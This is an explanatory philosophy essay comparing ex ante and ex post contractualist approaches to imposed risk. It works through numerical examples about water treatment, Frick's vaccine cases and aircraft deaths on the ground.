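# Judging Imposed Risks by Prospects or by Outcomes

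## What it means to judge a risk by prospects or by outcomes

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with when people may expose others to a chance of harm. Philosophers have long disagreed about the moment from which to judge such risks. Ex ante evaluation (Latin for "from before") means judging a policy by the prospect it gives each person at the time of decision (the possible outcomes for that person and their probabilities). Ex post evaluation ("from after") means judging it by the benefits and burdens people end up with, as far as anyone can foresee them. The two verdicts often agree, but they conflict when a policy gives every person a good prospect and someone will very likely die because of it.

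Suppose the water in a town of a thousand people gives every resident sore joints for life. The council can add a chemical that cures everyone but also gives each resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal reaction. The expected number of deaths is one, and nobody can tell beforehand who will react. Life with sore joints rates 9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health).

Before the decision, the council can truthfully tell each resident that the treatment is in her interest, because her expected well-being is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with it and a certain 9 without it. After Tom dies, the council can still truthfully tell his family that the treatment was the best choice for him given everything anyone knew. His family can reply that the council knew somebody would probably die, that his neighbours gained only comfortable joints, and that without the treatment none of them would have lost anything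 close to what he lost.

### Scanlon's contractualism

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what it takes to justify an act to a person, which contractualist philosophers have argued about most. The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out their theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The agreement is hypothetical. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Scanlon's parties do know their own circumstances, and they take account of other people because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

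For contractualists, only personal reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle. I may object to what a principle does to me, but not on behalf of a crowd or because the world would contain less happiness. But my reasons can go beyond my welfare. Someone who loses out under a rule that assigns burdens by race can object to the disrespect as well as to the burden. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains that contractualists work with "standpoints", meaning the reasons that people in a given position normally have, rather than with the quirks of actual individuals.

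A complaint, in this literature, is one person's objection to a policy based on how it affects that person. Every policy worth discussing gives somebody a complaint, so contractualists need a way to tell when it is reasonable to press one. Scanlon's 1982 essay supplied the test now called the Greater Burden Principle. Under this test, you cannot reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. If a principle would leave me with a broken finger, but under every alternative somebody else would lose a hand, I have to withdraw my complaint.

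The strongest single complaint decides because complaints are compared one at a time. If mine is much stronger than anyone's on the other side, no one there can ask me to give way, however many of them there are. The procedure is therefore to find the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, and to choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Endörfer's example is killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is against death, while each of the others can complain only of slight discomfort, and their number does not make any of those complaints stronger.

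### Jones and the World Cup

Utilitarians would add up the discomforts. Adding up different people's complaints, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one, is called aggregation. Scanlon's best-known argument against it is a case called the Transmitter Room, which Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the staff must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon expects readers to agree that the staff should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

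Bertram, presumably joking, doubted that the case works as an appeal to commonly held convictions. One of his commenters objected more seriously that Jones needs rescue from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit, so a reader who thinks harms matter more than benefits may side with Jones without having any view about adding. The same commenter conceded that few people think preventing a harm always beats providing a benefit, so the millions of viewers still pose some problem for the aggregator. That seems about right. The case is good evidence that trivial losses do not add up to a grave one, but weaker evidence against adding in general.

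Other cases push the opposite way. John Taurek imagined a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown, so comparing complaints strictly one by one produces a tie, perhaps to be settled by a coin toss. Scanlon answered that each of the five can object to a coin toss because it treats her presence as making no difference. Michael Otsuka and others have disputed that this avoids aggregation. Derek Parfit raised harder cases. If the choice is between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years less a day, the one person has the largest complaint, but hardly anyone thinks that settles whom to spare. Contractualists can accept that the one person should be spared, or they can treat nearly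 equal complaints as equal and let numbers break the tie. Some of their allies prefer limited aggregation, which allows lesser complaints to add up against a graver one if each is serious enough in comparison.

People find the ban appealing despite these cases because of an idea that Rawls made famous as the separateness of persons. As Steuwer (2021) puts the objection in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, utilitarians treat everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to one entity. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for her own later health because she gets both the pain and the health, but nobody gets both Tom's death and his neighbours' joints.

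### Counting a complaint when nobody knows who will be hurt

Bob, Jones and the swimmers on the rocks all face certain harm, and the person deciding can identify them. The town council had no such knowledge. If it had known that Tom would react to the chemical, and had no way to keep him from the water, his complaint would be 9 points against 1 for each neighbour, and every contractualist would leave the water alone. But Fried (2015) observed in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that no conduct is certain in advance to harm anyone, since even a gun pointed at someone's head may misfire. A contractualist who wants to guide actual decisions therefore needs a way to measure complaints against risks.

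On the ex ante reading, a person's complaint depends on her prospect at the time of decision. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the rule: take the complaint she would have if the harm were certain, and reduce it in proportion to the harm's improbability. This is the discounted complaint:

discounted complaint = size of the harm × probability of the harm

When a policy could burden someone in several ways, Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, multiplies each possible burden by its likelihood, adds the products, and compares the total with the person's expected benefits, calculated the same way. Each resident of the town has a 0.001 chance of losing 9 points, so her discounted complaint is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. Her expected benefit is 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, which leaves her 0.99 ahead. So on balance no resident has a complaint against treating the water, and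 each has a complaint of 0.99 against leaving it untreated. The adding all happens within one person's prospect, which contractualists have never objected to.

On the ex post reading, the complaint depends on how people end up, and someone ends up dead. Endörfer specifies that this is the outcome to be expected if the policy goes ahead, whatever then happens. If by luck no one in the town reacts to the chemical, that does not show the council was right to use it. Sophia Reibetanz (later Reibetanz Moreau), an early defender of the ex post reading, held that if we know that a principle will affect someone in a certain way, that person's complaint has the full magnitude of the harm, even if we cannot say who it is. Tom's complaint is then 9 and the strongest complaint on the other side is 1, so the council may not treat the water.

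Reibetanz's rule applies "as long as we know" that someone will be harmed, but in the town we can't be sure of this. If the residents' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Steuwer gets the same figure for forty million people who each face an independent risk of one in forty million, with a 26 per cent chance of at least two deaths and an 8 per cent chance of at least three. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people runs a risk of roughly 1 in *n*, and takes this to mean that a victim is nearly certain. For independent risks, this overstates the chance of a victim. It would take about five thousand residents at the same individual risk to bring the chance of a death above 99 per cent.

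Steuwer thinks it is arbitrary to count complaints at full size only when someone is certain to be harmed, and to discount them otherwise. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other, so that someone is certain to be hurt. If we then allow for the tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and hurts no one, a victim is no longer certain, but nothing morally relevant has changed. Steuwer is not an ex post contractualist himself, but he proposes that those who are should rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and discount the complaint of "the worst-off person" by the chance that nobody is harmed at all. In the town example, that gives 0.63 × 9, or about 5.7 points, which is still well above 1.

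The size of the town now affects whether the treatment is permissible. With 117 residents, the chance of any death falls to about 11 per cent, the worst-off person's discounted complaint drops just below 1, and the treatment becomes permissible. With 118, it is forbidden again. An ex ante contractualist will find this difference absurd, because each resident's own prospect is identical in the two towns. An ex post contractualist can answer that a policy that will probably kill someone is a different act from one that probably won't, although the sharp cut-off is harder to accept.

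### The ex ante Pareto principle

The ex ante reading rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, which Rüger quotes from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. It holds that if one option has higher expected utility for every person than every other option has, we should choose it. The town's water treatment meets this condition. Johann Frick, who argued for the ex ante view with an example about vaccines, supports the principle by dividing such a policy into many gambles, each involving one person. If the treatment is plainly the right choice for Ann when she is the only resident, and for Tom when he is, it is hard to see how it becomes wrong when they live in the same town. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but argues that contractualists should resist it.

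Ex ante contractualism applies to some cases that the ex ante Pareto principle does not cover. Suppose one resident already has healthy joints. The chemical exposes her to risk without benefiting her, so the treatment no longer has higher expected utility for every person, and the principle does not apply. The ex ante contractualist still compares complaints. The resident's complaint against the treatment is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and each neighbour's complaint against withholding it is 0.99, so the treatment goes ahead.

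Some contractualists worry that this result comes too easily. When everyone faces the same risks and gets the same benefits, the policy that is best for each person in expectation is also best for the total, so the ex ante contractualist and the utilitarian will always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a standing objection that the theory may collapse into utilitarianism in practice. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents this as one side of a dilemma. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they will struggle to justify most public policy, and if they go fully ex ante, it becomes unclear what they recommend besides ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James takes the ex ante side and thinks contractualists can still distinguish their view from utilitarianism. The example supports him at least in part, because the two views agree only while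 the risks are equal. Once the council can name the person who will die, the ex ante contractualist protects him, while the utilitarian still treats the water.

Welfare economists have had a version of the same dispute since the 1950s. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that society must rank risky prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, given three assumptions: each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, society does so too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The third assumption is closely related to ex ante Pareto, so the theorem seems to lead directly from judging risks by prospects to adding up utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption. If Ann and Ben would value an indivisible prize equally, giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it produce the same expected sum of utilities, but Diamond thought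 the toss better because it gives Ben a chance.

Ex ante contractualists can side with Diamond here, since Ben's complaint against the outright gift is twice as large as either person's complaint against the toss. They can also avoid Harsanyi's conclusion, because they compare complaints person by person and need not suppose that society ranks prospects by expected utility. On the ex post reading, the toss is harder to recommend, because one person gets the prize and the other gets nothing with either the toss or the gift. A defender of the toss has to find some further complaint Ben has against the gift, perhaps that he never had a chance.

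### Scanlon changes his mind

In 1998 Scanlon took the ex post side. One of his worries was a rule for conscripting a few people at random into painful medical experiments. Such a rule could be a good bet for everyone in advance, but he thought people could still reasonably reject it. He revised his position in Scanlon (2013), *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, part of an exchange that began with an example Voorhoeve had raised against Scanlon's account of responsibility. Scanlon concluded that the problem lay in how contractualists take account of risk. According to Rüger, he credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

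Accounts differ on how far he moved. Suikkanen says he endorsed the ex ante view. According to the abstract of the reply, he argues only that the risk of harm should "sometimes" count on an ex ante basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among the majority of contractualists, who now hold either the ex ante view or some hybrid. Reibetanz Moreau, Otsuka and Rüger have defended the ex post view, and a recent survey by Rüger still presents the two views as the main opposing approaches.

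## Mass vaccination: the case for judging by prospects

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, the finished version of the article that Scanlon credited for his change of mind, supposes that a virus will kill one million young children unless they receive a vaccine. The authorities can produce only one kind, and every child will get it. Rüger sets out three candidates:

- Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
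- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does nothing, in which case the child dies. The risks are independent, so its failure for one child has no bearing on whether it fails for another.
- Vaccine 3 is certain to leave 999,000 children in full health and certain to do nothing for the other 1,000, because of something in their genotype. Doctors know who these children are.

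Frick has the authorities choose between Vaccines 1 and 2 in one case and between Vaccines 1 and 3 in another, but never among all three.

Every death in the example comes from the virus, and a child whom Vaccine 2 fails to protect is no worse off than if she had received nothing. That makes the authorities' position easier to defend than that of the town council, whose chemical itself killed Tom. Suikkanen thinks Vaccine 2 is intuitively the right choice, and supports this by pointing out that people accept immunising children against serious non-fatal diseases despite a known chance of fatal side effects. The comparison is imperfect, because a side effect kills a child who would have survived the disease, so someone could favour Vaccine 2 and still doubt the immunisation programme.

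### The strongest complaint against each vaccine

Rüger rates full health at 10, death at 0 and life with one paralysed leg at 8. The simplest measure of a child's complaint is how far the vaccine leaves her below full health.

If we judge by prospects, every child has a complaint of 2 under Vaccine 1, since each is certain to lose that much. Under Vaccine 2, each child's complaint is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Under Vaccine 3, each of the 1,000 named children is certain to lose everything and has a complaint of 10, while the others have none.

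If we judge by outcomes, Vaccine 1 again gives every child a complaint of 2, but with Vaccine 2 some children die, and each of them has a complaint of 10. An ex post contractualist might discount this figure for the chance that nobody dies, as Steuwer recommends, but here the discount is negligible. The chance that Vaccine 2 works for all million children is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 3 × 10^-435.

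| | Strongest complaint, by prospects | Strongest complaint, by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 (every child) | 2 (every child) |
| Vaccine 2 | 0.01 (every child) | 10 (about 1,000 children nobody can name) |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 (1,000 named children) | 10 (the same 1,000 children) |
| Order of choice | 2, then 1, then 3 | 1, then 2 and 3 roughly level |

The ex post contractualist would gain little by using the number of deaths to break the tie between Vaccines 2 and 3. The expected number of deaths with Vaccine 2 is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, with about equal chances of being above or below 1,000. A utilitarian would also rate these two vaccines equally, at an expected total of 9.99 million points each, but would rate both above Vaccine 1, which yields 8 million. Of the three theories, only ex ante contractualism distinguishes Vaccine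 2 from Vaccine 3.

All three complaints of 10 in the table are too high when Vaccine 1 is the alternative. Rüger points out that a child who dies under Vaccine 3 would have lived with one paralysed leg under Vaccine 1, not in full health. Her complaint is therefore 8, as is that of a child whom Vaccine 2 fails. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this, and calls the corrected complaints "presumably much weaker", although on his own figures they are weaker by only a fifth. The order of choice does not change, since 8 is still far more than 2.

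The corrected result depends heavily on how the disability is rated. If life after Vaccine 1 rated 4 instead of 8, a child who would die from Vaccine 3 would have a complaint of 4 against it, and a healthy child would have a complaint of 6 against Vaccine 1. Both kinds of contractualist would then have to choose Vaccine 3 and let the thousand die. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can deny that complaints are measured only by lost well-being. As Suikkanen notes, Scanlon himself did not reduce complaints to well-being.

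### From one child to a million

Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 begins with a single patient. In Rüger's version she is Ann, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the authorities care only about what is good for Ann. Vaccine 1 gives her a certain 8. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. They should give her Vaccine 2.
2. Giving Vaccine 2 to a million children amounts to a million gambles like Ann's, with the same possible outcomes and the same odds.
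3. So at the time of decision, Vaccine 2 is in the best interest of every child.
4. The authorities can justify to each child a policy that is in her best interest. They cannot justify to any child a policy that is worse for all of them.

The first step does not depend on exact figures. Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as she rates life with a paralysed leg below 9.99, so she need only think it slightly worse than full health.

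If the authorities choose Vaccine 2, they can tell every child, including one who is dying, "we did what was in your own best interest." If they choose Vaccine 1, they cannot truthfully say this to any of the million children. An ex post contractualist who chose Vaccine 1 could instead tell a child on crutches that any other vaccine would have left some child much worse off than she is. The child might answer that nobody who cared only about that other child would have chosen Vaccine 1 for him either. The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree about step 4, which is whether acting in a person's interest at the time of decision is enough to justify the result to her.

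Frick also uses the one-child case against ex post contractualism. As Suikkanen reports the argument, a child called Clara is the only patient, and she takes Vaccine 2 and dies. She has no ground for complaint, because the gamble was a good one for her. Suppose instead that a child among a million takes the same vaccine at the same odds and also dies. According to the ex post contractualist, his complaint is strong enough to rule out Vaccine 2. He differs from Clara only in what was bound to happen to other people, and contractualists are not supposed to let that strengthen anyone's personal complaint. Frick calls this aggregation across possible worlds. The ex post contractualist combines each child's small chance of dying, over all the ways things might go, into one certain death that belongs to no child in particular, though without adding up different children's losses within one outcome.

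Michael Otsuka, discussing a similar case that Steuwer also discusses, answers that this sum is unlike the combined annoyance of millions of football fans, because a real person will suffer the death but nobody suffers the fans' total annoyance.

Frick's account of his opponents' reasoning is also questionable. On his account, they think the dead child can complain because someone else would have died if he had been lucky. That is false if the risks are independent, since one fewer child would have died if he had lived. Ex post contractualists would do better to say that Clara's case is special because all the gains and losses fall within one life, whereas among the million children, one keeps the use of his leg and another dies.

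That reply also has a weakness. The survivor does not benefit from the other child's death, and the dead child's dose would have failed whether or not the survivor had been vaccinated. Their interests conflict only because the authorities must give everyone the same vaccine. If the factories could make both vaccines and parents chose for their own children, then on Rüger's figures they would all pick Vaccine 2, and about a thousand children would still die. It is hard to see why limited factory capacity should mean that the authorities wrong some of the children by making the same choice. An ex post contractualist could say that the parents' consent makes the difference, but then the objection to Vaccine 2 would no longer be simply that some children die.

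### Luckless and doomed children

Frick calls the children who die after receiving Vaccine 2 "luckless" and the children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help "doomed". At the time of decision, nothing distinguishes a luckless child from the others, and chance later determines who dies. A doomed child's fate is already fixed. With Vaccine 2, "we know that someone will die", whereas with Vaccine 3, "there is someone whom we know will die". Similarly, we can know that some raffle ticket will win, but we can know that a particular ticket will win only if the draw is rigged.

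Frick's four steps fail for a doomed child. Vaccine 3 gives him 0 and Vaccine 1 gives him 8, so nobody who cared only about him would choose Vaccine 3, and the authorities could not tell him that they acted in his interest. Frick thinks the ex post view is seriously flawed because it gives luckless and doomed children the same complaint. Rüger thinks the distinction between them is much less important.

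Suikkanen accepts that a doomed child intuitively has the more serious complaint, but thinks an ex post contractualist can explain why. He proposes that a person looking back can object both to the harm she suffered and to the risk under which she lived. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, and the gun does not fire. Smith is uninjured but can still object to the risk. If the gun fires, that objection remains and adds to the objection to the killing. A doomed child and a luckless child both die, but the doomed child faced the greater risk, so his total complaint is greater. This adds objections only within one person's complaint, which Scanlon permits.

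Suikkanen also uses the proposal to reach Frick's verdict in favour of Vaccine 2. Vaccine 1 is certain to leave every child with a paralysed leg. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can object to the death, but the risk of it was small. If risks count heavily enough, a child with a paralysed leg has the larger total complaint.

If the size of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, then on Rüger's figures a point of risk must count for slightly more than three points of actual harm for Vaccine 2 to come out ahead. A child on crutches has lost 2 points and had a risk of 1 × 2 = 2. An unlucky child given Vaccine 2 has lost 8 points compared with Vaccine 1 and had a risk of 0.001 × 8 = 0.008. With risk and harm weighted equally, the totals are 4 and 8.008, so Vaccine 1 still wins.

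This is hard to reconcile with Suikkanen's claim that a person shot at point-blank range objects mainly to the killing. If the weights are three to one, the victim's objection to the near-certain risk would be about three times as strong as the objection to the death itself. Suikkanen leaves the weights open and claims only that some versions of his view favour Vaccine 2, but those versions will need a more complex way of weighing risks.

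### Real and artificial ignorance

Ex ante contractualists may seem to have brought back Rawls's veil of ignorance. They justify Vaccine 2 by what is good for children who do not yet know how they will fare, and Scanlon deliberately left such ignorance out of his theory. Suikkanen states the worry by quoting Frick, who writes that imagining people choosing under a veil "fails to give each person the separate and individual concern that she is due" and that moral principles need a justification "without any artificial informational restrictions".

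Frick can accept this and keep his view, as Vaccine 3 shows. Suppose that the children, or people choosing for them, had to decide behind a veil. They would know that Vaccine 3 cannot help 1,000 of the million, but each would have forgotten whether she was one of them. Each would then give herself a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and judge Vaccine 3 to be as good as Vaccine 2, since both would have an expected utility of 9.99, well above the 8 that Vaccine 1 offers.

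The ex ante contractualist does not use a veil of ignorance. The doctors know which children Vaccine 3 will fail, and on the available facts those children's prospect is certain death. Justifying the policy to a doomed child by saying he would have accepted it had he not known who he was would ignore what everyone knows about him. The ignorance about Vaccine 2 is real, because no one, including the doctors, knows which children it would fail.

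As Rüger observes, Frick understands the probabilities as epistemic, meaning that they measure people's uncertainty given their evidence. If the doctors had tested every child and then lost the results, their ignorance would be real and each child's odds would again be 999 in 1,000, so Frick would have to treat Vaccine 3 like Vaccine 2.

### When the children's risks differ

Frick's third step depends on Vaccine 2 being better for each child, which may not hold if their prospects differ. Suppose doctors can identify some children for whom it is more dangerous. On Rüger's figures, Vaccine 2 remains the better bet for a child as long as her chance of dying is below 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, her expected utility is 7 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1, so she has a complaint of 1 against Vaccine 2. Each ordinary child has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1, so an ex ante contractualist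 will still choose Vaccine 2. But the contractualist must now justify that choice to the child at 30 per cent by the greater loss each ordinary child would otherwise have faced, because Vaccine 2 was not in her own interest.

Once her risk reaches about 40 per cent, her complaint is as strong as theirs, and beyond that point the decision switches to Vaccine 1. A doomed child is one whose risk is 100 per cent. The number of such children makes no difference, because complaints are compared one at a time. If a single child out of the million had a 50 per cent risk with Vaccine 2, her complaint would be 3, and the authorities would have to give everybody Vaccine 1, leaving the other 999,999 children with a paralysed leg for the sake of one who might have been fine. Frick avoids such results by letting moral principles from outside contractualism overrule it when the numbers become large enough.

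Rüger notes that ex post contractualists could make the same move in favor of Vaccine 2. They could say that Vaccine 1 is right in principle but that leaving a million children disabled is too great a loss. On his figures, Vaccine 1 leads to a loss of 2 million points of well-being, and Vaccine 2 to an expected loss of 10,000. He distrusts the move whoever makes it, because a theory is hard to test if its defenders appeal to other principles whenever it gives an unwelcome answer.

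John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, takes up a puzzle from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. It seems right to save the greater number and also right to save the people most at risk, but a programme that reaches everyone may save more lives than one aimed at the few in greatest danger, while offering each participant very little. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many such cases, however one interprets probability, but that it may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. He concludes that the theory identifies important considerations but is not a complete ethics of risk.

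Even children with identical odds may differ in how they, or their parents, feel about gambling. Scharding (2020) objects that the ex ante approach ignores this, so that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk it allows. Scharding suggests adjusting the theory to the population's average risk preference, drawing on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational risk aversion, in which a cautious person can give the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. This changes very little for the vaccines. Someone who squares the probability, a fairly strong form of caution, values Vaccine 2 at 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, and would still choose it over Vaccine 1. The objection is stronger against policies that are only slightly better than the alternative.

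### When the children's risks are linked

Frick stipulates that the risks are independent, but his expected utilities do not depend on this. Steuwer discusses two cases from Otsuka that differ in whether the risks are independent. In both, a government must avert a disaster either by a method that would cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Florida, to lose a leg, or by a method that endangers forty million Californians. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one Californian at random. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one in forty million chance of firing. No Californian has a self-interested reason to prefer one case to the other. Otsuka judges that in Wheel the government should let Bob lose his leg. Steuwer thinks the government may use the wheel, because before it spins no Californian faces more than a one in forty million risk.

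A vaccine on the model of Wheel would fail exactly 1,000 children chosen by lot. Ann's expected utility would still be 9.99, and Frick's conclusion would still follow. But it would be less natural to describe the policy as a million separate gambles, because each child's escape would slightly raise the others' risk of death, and if one victim had been spared, another child would have died. Someone who accepts Vaccine 2 because it merely repeats Clara's choice a million times therefore has a reason to hesitate over the lottery, although an ex ante contractualist will see none.

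At the other extreme, a single fault in production could decide whether Vaccine 2 worked for all the children or for none. Ann's prospect would be the same, but the authorities would now be accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million children die. The ex ante contractualist would still choose Vaccine 2. An ex post contractualist who follows Steuwer's advice on discounting would now choose it too, because any death has become unlikely, which lowers the strongest complaint against it from 8 to 0.008.

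## Air travel: the charge that judging by outcomes forbids ordinary life

The children in Frick's vaccine cases all stood to gain from the vaccine that might fail them, but people on the ground may gain nothing from the aircraft that might crash into them. When an Air India airliner crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, it killed 19 people on the ground, according to India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. Such accidents are rare, and the danger to any given person is minute. But if a country allows flying for long enough, it is practically certain that an aircraft will kill someone on the ground.

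Each person's risk of being killed on the ground by an aircraft can be tiny even when such deaths are almost certain to occur within a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 100 million people a crash kills four people on the ground once every two years on average. That makes two deaths a year, so each resident's risk is 1 in 50 million a year and about 1 in 625,000 over eighty years. If the crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.5, or 39 per cent, in any single year and 1 − e^−5, or more than 99 per cent, over ten years.

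As before, a full life rates 10 and death rates 0. The traveller with most to lose from a ban on flying, perhaps someone whose family lives overseas, would lose, say, one point. If we judge by prospects, a resident's complaint against flying is 10 ÷ 625,000, or 0.000016, and the traveller's complaint against a ban is 1, so flying is permitted. But somebody will die within a few years, and if we judge by outcomes, that person has a complaint of about 10. The traveller's complaint is still 1, and the millions of other travellers add nothing to it. The ex post contractualist therefore apparently has to ban flying.

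The same reasoning applies to activities other than flying. Endörfer mentions a car whose brakes fail on the way to work and an electrical appliance that short-circuits and starts a fire. Builders die putting up bridges that save other people a few minutes. Each of these activities gives many people a modest benefit and, over enough repetitions, kills someone.

### Four versions of the charge

Scanlon (2025) reports in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that Elizabeth Ashford, in a 2003 article on how much his theory demands of people, argued that comparing complaints leads to an extremely demanding duty to help those in need. She did not hold this against the theory, because she thought it a fitting response to the present state of the world. She objected instead that the theory would demand too much even in better conditions. Falling aircraft are a good example, since they would still kill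 people in a world without poverty.

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, is more hopeful. He thinks contractualists are well placed to explain why it can be reasonable to accept a risk of some harm that nobody may inflict directly, though he finds it hard to say what "directly" means here. But on Fried's account of his argument, a person may go for a drive because the risk she imposes is very small, whereas a government setting speed limits must meet a stricter standard, because it imposes small risks on so many people that some harm becomes "an actuarial certainty". By this argument, an aviation authority must meet the stricter standard too.

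Fried thinks this contrast is confused. If a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and ten million people receive it, "a one in a million chance of death for each person" and "ten expected deaths" describe the same injections. Likewise, it can't be right that a driver may go 40 miles an hour because she will probably hit nobody, while the government must limit everyone to 25 because some driver will hit someone. So ex post contractualists must decide whether a statistical certainty counts as a certainty. If it does, almost everything people do is certain to kill when enough of them do it, and anyone who could look ahead and find herself the victim may veto it. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term she takes from John Broome. If a statistical certainty doesn't count, almost nothing is certain to kill, and the ex post contractualist ends up judging nearly everything by prospects.

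*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* describes a similar dilemma. James says that outcome-based objections would put contractualism at odds with common sense in much the way that utilitarianism is, and contractualists had hoped to fit common sense better than utilitarians do.

Someone who judges by prospects, as James does, can still disagree with a cost-benefit analyst about airports. Suppose a new runway would give fifty people living at the end of it a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of death from a crash, and would save a million travellers time worth 0.01 points each. The cost-benefit analyst compares an expected loss of 50 × 0.1 = 5 points with a gain of 10,000 and builds the runway. The ex ante contractualist compares one neighbour's complaint of 0.1 with one traveller's complaint of 0.01 and refuses, at least until the neighbours have somewhere else to live.

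Fried accepts that a rule of this kind is a real and even desirable alternative to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. She doubts that it matters much in practice, because we seldom know who faces more than the average risk. Runways are an exception, since we can see from a map who lives at the end of them. She also guesses that contractualists will refuse to protect the few when doing so becomes too expensive, as Frick did in his vaccine example.

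### Scanlon's reply: reasonable precautions

Scanlon saw the problem in 1998. According to Fried, his answer was that someone who acts in a way that is sure to cause serious harm has almost certainly failed to take due care, but someone who merely risks harm acts permissibly if she takes reasonable precautions. Anything stricter would be "too confining". He used this to explain why a company may build new transmission towers to improve television reception, although some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Airlines inspect their engines and train their pilots, so flying seems permissible too.

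The difficulty is deciding how much care is enough. Suppose a further engine check would add a dollar to every fare and prevent one death on the ground every ten years. If we compare outcomes one person at a time, we weigh someone's life against one traveller's extra dollar per flight, so the airlines must carry out the check. The same reasoning requires the next check and the one after, until fares are so high that hardly anyone can fly. Even then, the traveller with most to lose has lost one point, while the victim would have lost ten. Stopping earlier requires weighing the combined cost of a check to all travellers against the number of lives it saves, which is cost-benefit analysis.

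Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, raises this charge against legal theorists who say that conduct is wrong when it harms someone for lack of due care. She treats the level of precaution as part of the act, so driving at 50 miles an hour is one act and driving at 65 is another. Saying that drivers must take due care leaves open which of these acts is permissible, which was the original question. When theorists do specify what due care requires, she finds the result hard to distinguish from weighing total costs against total benefits. The standard may still settle who should pay the victims, which is a separate question.

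The words "too confining" suggest a better argument, which Scanlon has developed for other purposes in his recent paper. He thinks we should compare the general effects of living under a principle as well as the effects of particular acts, because everyone has reason to want security and some control over her own life. In his main example, which comes from Derek Parfit, Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. Scanlon thinks Grey may keep the organ. If a principle obliged people to give up organs whenever someone else would benefit more, nobody would have secure possession of her body, and White could lose the organ to the next person who needed it more.

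A ban on all conduct that eventually kills someone would also restrict everyone, including the people it was meant to protect. No one could drive, build a house or wire it for electricity. This is a strong reason to reject such a ban, perhaps as strong as a victim's complaint. But it shows only that people must be free to take some risks. It does little to justify any particular activity that people could give up and still live much as before. Life without sightseeing flights would not be confining, and most people would not find life without airlines confining either.

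The towers also differ from air travel in who consents to the risk. Fried notes that Scanlon explicitly requires the construction workers to consent. Passengers and crew consent to flying, at least in some sense, but the people in the houses below do not. The appeal to precautions is therefore a fairly good defence of dangerous trades and of the risk flying poses to those on board, but it does not account for the deaths on the ground.

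### Knowing that someone will die

Some ex post contractualists would rather keep the thought behind their view, that it matters morally if someone is certain to be killed. When nobody knows that someone will be killed, they can discount the possible victim's complaint by its probability, as Reibetanz did. One way to develop this idea is to separate the wrongness of an action from the wrongness of a decision. The action is wrong because somebody actually dies, and the knowledge that somebody will die is the reason to decide against it. The decision to vaccinate Frick's single patient, Clara, could then be right even if the action turns out badly. Defenders of ex post contractualism also argue that if a good prospect for each person is all that matters, governments may be permitted to run much greater risks than they currently do.

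The position leads to odd results for air travel. Suppose the imagined country has a million flights a year. The chance that a given flight will kill somebody on the ground is then 1 in 2 million, and Steuwer's method of discounting gives the worst-off person a complaint of 10 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.000005. Almost any passenger would lose more than that by staying at home, so the pilot may take off. Now suppose the aviation authority must decide whether to permit a whole year of flying. The chance of a death is 39 per cent, so the discounted complaint is 3.9, while the traveller with the most to lose from a ban has a complaint of 1. The authority must refuse, although each of the million flights is permissible on its own.

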